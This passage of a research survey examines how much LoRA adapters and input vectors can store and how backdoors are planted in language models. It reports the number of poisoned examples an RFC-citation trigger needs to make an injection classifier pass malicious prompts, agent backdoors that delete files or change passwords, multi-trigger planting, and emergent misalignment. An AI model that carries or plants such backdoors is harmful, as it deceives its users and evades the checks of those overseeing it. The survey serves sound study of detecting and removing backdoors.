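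Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied this effect on two 8-billion-parameter models. They first fitted a formula to the average reduction in loss per token, ΔL, which is proportional to the number of bits saved:

ΔL = C r^α ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and C, α, β and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. The fit was close (R² above 0.98) for both meaningful text and random tokens. If β were 1 and b were 0, doubling the length of the text would halve the saving per token and leave the total saving unchanged, as expected for a store with fixed capacity.

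Some adapters had an average loss near zero but still reproduced almost none of the text. Greedy decoding is certain to choose the correct token if its probability is above one half, but may choose another if it is below, and a single wrong token changes the context for everything after it. Xu and colleagues found that the correct token's probability stayed below one half at a few positions even as the rank increased. In one group of runs, a single position accounted for 28% of all first errors.

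They then changed the training to concentrate on tokens whose probability was still below one half. PhoneBook tests this kind of recall with made-up names and telephone numbers. A rank-64 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B recalled 59.3% of the numbers exactly after ordinary training and 100% after a version of the new method. On long random text, a rank-128 adapter on Qwen3-8B went from 40.0% of tokens correct to 100%. The adapters were the same size in each comparison, so ordinary training had left some of their usable capacity unused. Someone planting many pairs could presumably use the same method.

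An adapter trained on too many sequences can store less in total than one trained on fewer. Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the bits in 800 random sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200, but nothing measurable with 6,400. In that last case, it learned the general statistics of random tokens, which lowered the codelength of unseen sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but no training sequence had a codelength below 704 bits. Longer training might have changed this result.

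*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* found a gentler decline on PhoneBook and on a set of false statements about familiar facts, with ranks from 2 to 1,024 and up to 20,000 tokens of data. It also found that low ranks store the most per parameter. This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, but the two studies measured storage differently. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* measured the largest set that an adapter could recall above a fixed accuracy, while Tan and colleagues counted partial storage and trained until the total had nearly stopped rising. Also, 20,000 tokens is probably too little data to test how much a very large adapter can hold. In a further test with 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook data, several small adapters beat one large adapter with the same total number of parameters, provided that the right one was always active. This is more evidence that the single adapter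 was not limited by its number of parameters.

### What new facts do to old ones

Storing new content can also damage the model's existing abilities. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, using 21,036 questions built from an online knowledge base. They sorted the questions by how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them correctly, then trained rank-1 adapters, on the MLP matrices only, with up to 3,000 questions that the model never got right. The adapters learned all the answers when trained on 500 of these questions and 98% when trained on 3,000.

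An adapter of this shape has about 1.8 million parameters, or room for 3.5 million bits at the working rate. That is more than 1,000 bits for each of the 3,000 facts, and the answers were mostly short names, so the adapter was far from full. The side effects were already substantial, though, and they appeared even with very small sets of facts. After training on ten new facts, the model no longer gave a correct answer to 409 of the 2,732 questions it had always got right before. It also answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, whereas the original model's most common answer had come up 661 times.

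Training on new facts also made the model decline fewer questions. It originally declined to answer 3,189, saying, for example, that it could find no information. After training on one new fact, it declined 758, and after training on ten, it declined none. Scores also tended to fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer wrongly. Mixing in questions that the model already answered well often reduced the losses, but with ten such questions per new fact, the adapter learned only 48% of the 3,000 facts in the same number of training passes.

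Such side effects would make a large hidden store easier to notice, but they are not inevitable. Pletenev and colleagues used a harsh training recipe, with a high learning rate and, in the simplest runs, only new facts. Tan and colleagues' adapter kept most of the bits of its frequently repeated secrets and still answered 100% of the ordinary questions about new personnel records. However, they did not test its wider abilities, where Pletenev and colleagues found the damage.

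### How much one vector can hold

A single vector has far fewer numbers than an adapter, but it can still make a model reproduce a long text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector in front of a frozen model's input, where a token's vector would normally go, and adjusted it until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector of 4,096 numbers was enough for 1,568 tokens, or several pages of a novel.

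Much of that text did not have to come from the vector, because the model can predict a good deal of English by itself. With random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens, but the result in bits was nearly the same. The vector reduced the codelength by about 4,900 bits for novels and 4,500 for random words, or 1.1 to 1.2 bits per number in the vector. That rate is about half the working rate for a LoRA parameter. The total is about 7% of the 65,536 bits that 4,096 16-bit numbers could hold, and would be enough to store about 170 random eight-digit numbers.

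Even the 1,568-token figure depended on how Kuratov and colleagues scored recall. They gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step and required 99% of its next-token predictions to be right. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, let the model continue from its own output instead. Accuracy on texts of that length fell from 99.96% to 40%, and most errors started at the first or second token. They then lengthened the text one token at a time and kept only vectors that reproduced it perfectly. These vectors held 1,438 tokens on average, so a single vector can store nearly as much text as Kuratov and colleagues reported.

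The model does poorly on other tasks while the vector is present. Tarasov and colleagues made vectors that reproduced the opening of each question in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. They put each vector in front of its own question, so the model still had the full text, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On a version of MMLU that required written-out answers, the model produced no valid answers, although a random vector in the same place did almost no harm. When they blocked attention to the vector in the first several layers, normal performance returned but the model could no longer reproduce the stored text, so the same early computations that retrieve the text also disrupt other tasks.

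Tan and colleagues' prompt tuning also trained vectors at the input, but its 190 vectors stored only 0.19 bits per number. This is compatible with the cramming result because the tasks were different. A crammed vector has one text to produce, so the model needs no other cue. In the prompt-tuning test, the same vectors had to serve 64 different sequences, and the model had to identify the current one from the tokens so far. An adapter can build this selection into its weights, but an input vector has to rely on what the frozen layers already do.

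The models also differed greatly in size. Tan and colleagues' model had four layers and used vectors of 192 numbers. Tarasov and colleagues found that cramming works less well in shallow models. For example, Qwen3-8B could recover 774 tokens from one vector using all 36 of its layers, but only 119 using just the first layer. Kuratov and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, which is small but still larger than Tan and colleagues' model. It gained about 0.65 bits per number on random words.

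None of these experiments used the kind of steering vector that people publish. An input vector occupies its own position, and later tokens can attend to it or not, whereas a steering vector shifts the residual stream, often at every position. The results still suggest that a vector of 4,096 numbers may be able to hold a few thousand bits, enough for one long fixed message. Holding many separate responses is harder, because something other than the vector has to choose between them. A vector as full as the ones in these experiments would also be hard to hide, because the model would fail at ordinary tasks.

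### Storing new content and selecting an existing ability

In most of these tests, the content was new to the model. Much less information can be enough to bring out something that the model is already able to do. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions, while the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share. Training 13 of these numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is slightly too few to store eight random eight-digit numbers. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%.

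A method for solving math problems can't fit into 208 bits, so the model must already have contained most of it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update mainly changes the style of the answers, for example by making the model write longer solutions. They got these results with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn a reward. If each answer is graded only as right or wrong, the reward provides at most one bit per answer. Supervised training on written solutions also pushes the model to store their wording, and it reached only 83% with 13 parameters.

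Tan and colleagues' comparison of the same two methods fits this explanation. On three-digit addition, where the base model was already right 77% of the time, supervised training and GRPO both reached about 94%. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter stored about 57. GRPO stored nothing about the planted secrets. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were correct. It never produced a correct eight-digit number. Someone who wanted to plant new content would therefore use supervised training.

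Selection also depends on the abilities the base model already has. A random network has none to select, though it can store random tokens as well as a pretrained one. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models and found the same divide. With four parameters, GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems. With four or fewer, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. They also tried a gradient-free search, which tests different values of the few parameters and uses the scores to choose which to try next. This raised the gain on Qwen2.5-7B to 10.3 points but did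 little for the other three. Either those models had less untapped ability, or TinyLoRA's few directions could not reach it.

For a backdoor that selects an existing ability, such as writing French, most of the bits are needed to recognize the trigger. The TinyLoRA experiments did not include triggers, since the update changes how the model answers every problem. If each arbitrary trigger takes 20 bits, 208 bits could store at most ten, even if none were used for the payload. It is unknown whether training could fit even one trigger into 13 shared numbers.

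## Planting experiments: what one backdoor in an adapter requires

A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model has about 18 million parameters, which can hold about 37 million bits at the working rate of 2 bits per parameter. If the model can already produce the payload, one arbitrary trigger needs only about 20 bits. Capacity therefore doesn't limit a single backdoor. Training still has to find the right update, and Lelle measured how its success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the base model, the trigger phrase and the rank.

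### How many poisoned examples it takes

Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as benign or as injections, which are inputs written to make a language model ignore its instructions. The clean training set had 546 labeled prompts. Lelle kept all of these and poisoned the set by adding malicious prompts that contained the trigger and were labeled "benign". The trigger was a citation of one RFC, a numbered document in the series that includes internet standards. Most of the experiments used rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

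The table gives the share of 60 malicious test prompts that were not labeled "injection" when the trigger preceded them. Where Lelle trained three adapters with different random seeds, the table gives the average and standard deviation across the three.

| Poisoned examples | Adapters trained | Attack success | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | |
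| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 17 | 3 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 3 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 6.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | |

With ten poisoned examples, one of the 60 test prompts escaped, the same as with a clean adapter. With 25, about 4% of the training data, all 60 escaped. Training lasted 200 steps of 16 examples, so each example appeared five or six times and the trigger about 140 times. Gaperon used about a thousand times as many poisoned examples per trigger, but it trained a whole model, and its payload was a passage in another language instead of a one-word label.

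The measure may exaggerate how sudden the change is, because the classifier's answer changes only when the trigger raises the score for "benign" above the score for "injection". The trigger's effect on the scores could grow steadily with each added example, yet change almost no answers at 10 examples and all of them at 25.

Between those points, the outcome varied widely across adapters, most with 22 examples. Lelle attributes this to the choice of malicious prompts, some of which may teach the trigger better than others. But the seed that selected the prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

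Accuracy on ordinary test prompts hardly changed. The averages for 15 to 24 poisoned examples ranged from 94.5% to 96.8%, compared with 95.7% for the clean adapter in the table. The test set has only 116 prompts, so each prompt accounts for almost a percentage point. This result isn't limited to classifiers. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), backdoored versions of four public adapters, including a chatbot and a medical assistant, scored either higher than the originals on their stated tasks or no more than 1.5 points lower.

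A larger base model needed fewer poisoned examples. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same data and rank, five examples gave an average success rate of 25.6% (from 3% to 58% across three adapters). Ten examples gave 85.0%, and fifteen gave 96.1%, about three times the rate at 1.5B. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was slightly higher than for the smaller model. Lelle attributes the need for fewer examples to the base model's greater capacity. The adapter was also larger, at about 40 million parameters, because the model's matrices are larger. But neither adapter lacked capacity, so it is more likely that the larger model already represents the citation more distinctly, which makes the same amount of training more effective.

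### What the adapter learns to recognize

Every poisoned example in these runs contained the same phrase, and none paired a similar phrase with the correct label, so training did not penalize an adapter for responding to more than the exact trigger. To find out what the adapters had learned, Lelle put 42 different prefixes in front of the malicious test prompts.

The adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples responded to citations of any RFC but seldom to similar citations from other bodies. The section number in the trigger hardly mattered, since citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time with a section number and 90% without one. A section number alone activated it only 5% of the time. Changes in capitalization and spacing made no difference.

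The backdoor came to respond to other RFC citations as it became reliable. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the adapter first learns something close to the literal phrase and then reorganizes around the simpler feature. A threshold could produce the same pattern without reorganization. If other RFC citations push toward "benign" slightly less than the trained one does, they will need slightly more poisoned examples before they change the answer.

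The same training data made adapters for Llama 3.2 1B respond to the citation's opening word, "per", instead. Across three adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 71% of the time on average, though in one of them it worked no more than 30% of the time. In the other two, prefixes beginning with lowercase "per" worked 96% and 89% of the time, while those beginning with other letters worked 10% and 6% of the time. Uppercase "PER" mostly failed. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 90% and 85% of the time, apparently because Llama's tokenizer gives "perfunctory" the same first token as the trigger.

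Lelle then tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B again with a phrase about twice as long, which claimed an administrator's authorization in mostly common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, the phrase worked 79% of the time on average across the three adapters. Apart from close variants of the phrase, no other category of prefix worked more than 3% of the time. In one adapter, where the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, replacing the verb or the code at the end lowered this only to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. The adapter seems to have learned a combination of several words, perhaps because no single word was distinctive enough to act as the trigger.

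Lelle has no explanation for why "RFC" became an accidental trigger in Qwen and "per" in Llama. Without an explanation, even the person who plants a trigger can't tell in advance how many other phrases will activate the backdoor. Lelle's behavioral detector uses these accidental triggers.

### Which layers carry the signal

To locate the backdoor inside the model, Lelle used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Lelle ran a clean adapter and a poisoned one on the same 30 malicious prompts, all with the trigger, then reran the poisoned adapter with the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighboring layers at a time replaced by those from the clean adapter. If fewer prompts escape after a replacement, the backdoor's signal must pass through the replaced outputs.

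| Matrix type | Lowest attack success | Layers replaced at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None (no patching) | 73.3% | |
| Attention value matrix | 46.7% | 20–23 |
| MLP gate matrix | 10.0% | 17–20 |
| Last MLP matrix | 3.3% | 18–21 |

The strongest effects were in the second half of the model's 28 layers. Replacing the last MLP matrix's outputs in layers 18 to 21 left only one prompt in 30 escaping. Meng and colleagues treated this matrix, which writes the MLP's result into the residual stream, as a store of keys and values when they edited facts. The result also fits the measurements of Tan and colleagues, in which adapters on MLP matrices stored more than attention adapters of the same size.

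A patched output reflects changes to that matrix and to earlier layers, so patching shows where the signal passes, but the adapter may have created it earlier. Lelle concludes that the attention value matrices play no causal part, which seems too strong given that patching them lowered the success rate from 73% to 47% at one point. The experiment also covered only one pair of adapters and three of the seven matrix types. It left out the attention matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to. In the Gaperon models, attention heads assemble the trigger before an MLP produces the French, and the same could be true here.

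### Whether low rank protects against backdoors

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B at ranks 8 and 32, training three adapters at each rank with 25 poisoned examples. Attack success at rank 8 averaged 52.8%, with a range of 51.7% to 55.0%. At rank 32, all three adapters reached 100%. The 100% figure for rank 16 comes from a single adapter, but three others with 24 poisoned examples averaged 93.9%, so the gap between ranks 8 and 16 is probably real. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was between 95% and 97% at every rank.

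The lower figure at rank 8 is probably because the adapter had not learned enough in 200 steps. It had enough capacity, since a backdoor with one payload can work at rank 1 and a rank-8 adapter on this model still has 9 million parameters. At rank 16, 19 poisoned examples gave about the same success rate as 25 did at rank 8, which suggests that more examples could make up for a lower rank. Lelle did not test this or vary the length of training. Lelle also kept a at 16 in the formula W + (a/r)BA, so the scaling factor a/r was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32, which could account for some of the difference.

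Lyu and colleagues call low rank a fundamental bottleneck for triggers such as "cool car", which their image generators were supposed to treat quite differently from "car". The ranks in their main experiments were close to Lelle's: 8 in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and 16 in the network that produces the image. Poisoned examples made up 30% of their training data, compared with 4% of Lelle's. Even so, ordinary training almost always failed. The success rate on a second image generator was 4.9%, nearly the same as on the first.

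Lyu and colleagues' own experiments show that an adapter of the same rank could hold the backdoor, but ordinary training did not find it. The backdoor worked once they added the objective that pulls "cool car" toward its target, such as "cat". That adapter was also larger, but its size does not explain the improvement, because the success rate was low again when they removed the objective from the same design.

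The added objective also makes the problem easier. Once the text encoder represents "cool car" much as it represents "cat", the rest of the generator only has to draw a cat, which it can already do. When Lyu and colleagues made the objective too strong, plain "car" prompts also started to produce cats. The algebra predicts this leakage for triggers that resemble ordinary input.

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Lyu and colleagues' clean examples taught the adapter to draw cars for "car", so it had to treat two nearly identical prompts differently. Lelle's adapters never had to distinguish one RFC citation from another, and they didn't. One would expect this if low rank acts like a filter that passes only smooth changes, as in Lyu and colleagues' comparison. But Lelle trained only adapters, and full fine-tuning on the same data might blur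 the trigger just as much.

A fair test of the bottleneck would keep the data, the objective and a closely matched trigger fixed, and raise the rank step by step up to full fine-tuning. The closest comparison in Lyu and colleagues' results is with BadT2I, an earlier poisoning method that alters the base model itself and reached 75.2%, far above ordinary adapter training. But BadT2I also has its own training procedure, so rank may account for only part of the difference. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that low rank can make a backdoor harder to train, especially when the trigger closely resembles ordinary input, but does not prevent one.

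### Low rank and dispositions the model already has

For a change of disposition, which has no trigger, a lower rank can have the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. They asked eight questions unrelated to code, collected 800 responses at each rank, and used another language model to judge them.

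| Rank | Misaligned, of all responses | Misaligned, of coherent prose responses | Insecure code on programming requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Higher-rank adapters more often replied with code when the question did not call for it, which by itself would lower the figures in the first column. But the share among coherent prose responses also fell, so the extra code does not explain the trend. The insecure code that the adapters were trained to write became more common at rank 64, though unevenly. In a separate comparison, full fine-tuning on the same data produced misaligned responses only 0.3% of the time.

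Each row comes from a single training run. Rank-32 adapters gave 3.4% in Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison but 5.1% in this table, so the differences between neighboring rows may be partly noise. The fall from rank 1 to rank 64 is much larger than that gap.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small update has difficulty building a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so training uses a misaligned disposition already in the base model. They measured this disposition as a direction in the residual stream, subtracting the average activation on aligned responses from the average on misaligned ones, as one would to build a steering vector. The cosine between this direction and the one in which fine-tuning shifted the model's activations (1 for identical directions, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning it was −0.10,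 meaning the model had moved slightly away from the disposition, so full fine-tuning is not just the end point of raising the rank.

Before training, moving the model's activations along the misaligned direction made the insecure code easier to predict, while moving them along a random direction had almost no effect. This supports the explanation, but the same shift helped about 70% as much with secure code, and adapters trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Changing the training data gave better evidence. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the flawed code as part of a requested security exercise, misaligned responses at rank 32 fell from 4.75% to zero, presumably because a generally misaligned disposition no longer helped to predict code that someone had legitimately asked for.

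The effect of rank also depends on the model. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misaligned responses stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. At 7 billion, moving along the misaligned direction did not make the insecure code noticeably easier to predict, so training did little to push the model that way. A larger model does not necessarily become misaligned, however. An adapted Gemma-2-27B wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control, but gave misaligned responses only 1.7% of the time, against 0.5% for the control.

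Smaller models do become broadly misaligned when the training data are openly harmful. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice or critiques of sports plans. When they tested each adapter on four kinds of request, including the one in its training data, 83% of the responses were misaligned on average, compared with 7% for the base model. Drake and Eberstadt also found broad misalignment after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, at 24% for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 22% for the 32-billion one. The low-rank effect may therefore be specific to data like the insecure code, where the harm is not obvious from the text and a flexible enough update can learn only the narrow task.

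Lelle's backdoor weakened at low rank because the adapter had to learn a new condition, whether a phrase was present. The misaligned disposition needed no condition, and the base model already had a direction for it. Choosing a low-rank adapter as a precaution could therefore make a planted trigger less reliable but an unintended change of disposition more likely.

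## Planting experiments: how many triggers one model can hold

One backdoor uses so little of an adapter's capacity that hundreds should fit beside it. Researchers have planted anywhere from two to more than 24,000 at once, but these totals aren't directly comparable, because some experiments give several triggers the same payload and others give each trigger its own. The largest experiments use a single word as the payload, and most of them also train every weight in the model. A total reached with 8 billion trainable parameters does not apply to an adapter with 40 million.

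### Coexistence and joint activation

Suppose a model switches to French when an article contains "copper kettle" and to German when it contains "paper lantern". To test whether the two backdoors coexist, a researcher puts only one phrase in each article and checks that each phrase still triggers its own language. A joint activation test puts both phrases in the same article. The model can't write the same sentence in both languages, so at least one payload has to fail, regardless of the update's capacity. Joint activation is a better test of interference when the payloads are compatible, such as French and capital letters, because the model could produce both.

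*LoRA-Patch* (2026), which tests a defense against poisoned adapters, includes two backdoor designs that use the same three phrases. In the first, each poisoned training example contains one of the phrases, chosen at random, and any of them activates the backdoor, so the adapter has three triggers. In the second, every poisoned example contains all three phrases, and the backdoor is meant to need all of them at once, so together they form a single trigger.

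### Three triggers with one payload

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested whether triggers weaken one another. They fully fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on ten tasks, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive, with about 500 examples per task. Each trigger was a two-word name inserted into 150 mislabeled examples. They trained some models with one trigger and others with all three triggers.

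| Trigger | Llama 3.2 3B, alone / together | Gemma 2 2B, alone / together | Qwen 2.5 3B, alone / together |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5% / 88.2% | 98.6% / 98.8% | 89.1% / 89.1% |
| Martin King | 90.1% / 90.2% | 95.9% / 96.5% | 90.9% / 92.3% |
| Paris France | 91.7% / 91.5% | 94.4% / 94.9% | 91.2% / 90.7% |
| Tom Jerry (not planted) | 19.9% / 21.0% | 20.1% / 21.7% | 18.8% / 18.4% |

Attack success with all three triggers was within 1.5 points of the single-trigger rate in every case. The last row shows how often the models gave the wrong label anyway.

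All three triggers had the same payload, a wrong label, so they could share one direction inside the model. Sivapiromrat and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the triggers occupy separate regions. Because the payload was shared, an adapter could probably match the result, though they did not train one.

Their next experiment suggests that planting three similar names creates one broad trigger, which includes many phrases that nobody planted. They trained Llama on "James Bond" and two other names, chosen for how close their embeddings (the vectors that represent their tokens) were to those of "James Bond". With two close neighbors, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", the word "James" alone worked 71% of the time, compared with 43% when "James Bond" was the only trigger. When 20 other tokens separated "James" from "Bond", the success rate was 86% with close neighbors and 44%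 without them. Two distant neighbors made little difference in either test, so the extra poisoned examples can't explain the effect.

Adding backdoors can be much harder in other settings. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) makes a model give wrong answers on particular images only when it runs on certain hardware. The success rate fell as the number of target images rose from two to five, and stayed above 50% only up to four. This method has to place every target image close to the boundary between two answers, and the adjustments for different images can conflict. A text trigger that stands out from ordinary writing doesn't require such precise placement.

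### Two to four backdoors with different payloads

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave each trigger its own payload. They worked with Qwen3-8B as an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a file system or a bank account. A trigger might be the name of a city or a request in French, and a payload might be deleting a file or changing a password. When they planted one backdoor at a time, the model carried out the payload almost every time the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent.

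When Huang and colleagues planted two, three or four backdoors together, 30 of the 37 succeeded at least 95% of the time with the trigger and less than 5% of the time without it. The other seven did not meet that standard, perhaps because every run used the same learning rate and schedule. The researchers used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, so these numbers are not clear evidence about adapters.

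They then trained an unrelated backdoor into each model to test whether the earlier ones would survive. This erased about 56% of backdoors that had been alone in a model, but only 36% of those planted in groups. Many of the surviving backdoors had changed, and some triggers now set off the new backdoor's payload instead of their own. When the old and new triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the old one never kept its original payload. The poisoned examples had trained the model to write a short phrase when a trigger appeared, and the phrase was the same for all triggers of one type. The new training apparently kept this recognition step but changed what the model did next.

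When several backdoors were planted together, training against one also tended to disable the others. Huang and colleagues chose one known backdoor at a time and trained the model to continue the user's task when that backdoor's trigger appeared. In 52 of the 60 measurements on the other backdoors, the success rate fell below 5%. Training against a trigger based on network addresses had the least effect on the other backdoors.

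Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence about LoRA in *Backdoor4Good*, a study of harmless uses for backdoors. They trained models to perform four functions, each triggered by a marker in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model): refusing harmful requests, answering in a friendly style, naming the model's owner, and unlocking medical answers. They trained each function separately on four models, using 200 examples with the marker and 200 without it. On average, the functions appeared 97% of the time with the marker and less than 2% of the time without it. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 10 to 20 examples with the marker were enough for near-perfect results.

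Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still performed each function almost perfectly when they held all four. Gemma-2-9B kept three, but its medical function became much less reliable. Li and colleagues conclude that functions compete and that stronger ones can suppress weaker ones. Their evidence is mainly this one case, which was already the weakest of the sixteen function-model combinations they had trained separately, at 82%.

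It is also unclear whether all four markers were in the same prompt. Li and colleagues write that all the triggers were "enabled", which could mean only that the model had learned all four functions. If the markers appeared together, some payloads had to conflict, because a reply can't refuse a request and also grant access to the answer. Gemma's drop would then show which payload took precedence. If each marker appeared alone, the drop would be evidence that the functions interfered with one another during training. In either case, LoRA gave two of the models four different payloads with little visible loss.

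### Eight backdoors in one model

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors, two for each of four kinds of payload. The payloads switch the text to French or German, make its tone positive or negative, produce a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), or put everything in uppercase or lowercase. Each backdoor has its own trigger of three uncommon words.

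They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and planted the backdoors through continued pretraining rather than an adapter. Training lasted 50 steps of 1,024 texts each. For each backdoor, 1% of the texts in every step were poisoned, or about 500 examples per trigger in total. The two Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors, so they got only the other six.

Only Llama-3.1-8B learned all eight backdoors well. Bouger and colleagues mark at least one as weakly learned in each of the other models, for a total of nine weak backdoors, eight of which involve uppercase or lowercase. Limited capacity is an unlikely reason, because eight triggers with such simple payloads need no more than a few hundred bits. The scoring may partly explain the weak results, since a single letter in the wrong case counts as a failure. Model size also seems to matter, because seven of the nine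 weak backdoors were in the three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B largely kept its general abilities, scoring within one point of the original model on three standard benchmarks.

The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for another 20 steps on texts that sometimes contained its trigger, followed by the text's normal continuation. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also removed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly remained when other kinds were removed, but removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain these losses.

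In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that the Gaperon triggers work through the mechanism the model normally uses to choose a language, which may be why the two backdoors disappeared together. This does not explain why removing the lowercase backdoor also weakened the language backdoors, unless letter case and language share part of that mechanism.

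Bouger and colleagues suggest that the model might have learned to ignore any group of three strange words. But the "Bob" trigger has the same form and usually survived, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it.

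To study the overlap, they measured how much removing a backdoor changed each attention head and MLP. On texts containing the French trigger, they compared the changes from removing the French backdoor with those from removing each of the others. The French backdoor stayed strong until the two sets of changes were quite similar, then quickly collapsed (the rank correlation between the distance between the two sets and the backdoor's remaining success was 0.91). Some of this correlation is built into the method, because any training that stops the model from switching to French will probably change its activations on those texts in a similar way. The measurement is therefore more useful for describing how removal spreads than for explaining it.

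These results suggest that the model holds fewer than eight independent behaviors. Planting a German backdoor as a backup for a French one would add little protection, because the same training can remove both. Backdoors might overlap even more in an adapter, which has fewer directions to separate them, but this study did not test adapters.

### From hundreds of pairs to 24,576

Larger sets mostly consist of fixed pairs, in which a particular input produces a particular output. A 2023 competition on finding backdoors used models with 1,000 triggers and 100 target texts, with ten triggers for each target. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the planting method only as fine-tuning. Contestants were given the targets and had to find the triggers. They found many inputs that produced the right target, but the best methods recovered the planted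 triggers about as poorly as random guesses of similar sentences. Evidently, far more than 1,000 triggers worked, but not all of the additional ones were side effects of the planting, because this kind of search can also force chosen outputs from a clean model.

The largest sets of triggers come from fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a secret key and response that an owner plants in a model to recognize copies of it. If someone else's service gives the secret response to the key, it is probably running the owner's model. Owners want many fingerprints because using one as evidence may reveal it, and because they can give each customer a copy with a different set. *PREE* (2025) planted 250 and 500 fingerprints in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by editing weights directly. The models gave the correct response for 93 to 98% of them.

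Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 key-response pairs in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss on six standard benchmarks. They trained the model's existing weights, not an adapter. Each key was 16 tokens of ordinary English, and each response was one token. With earlier methods that paired English keys with random responses, the model's scores fell sharply beyond 256 pairs.

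### Why plausible responses cost less

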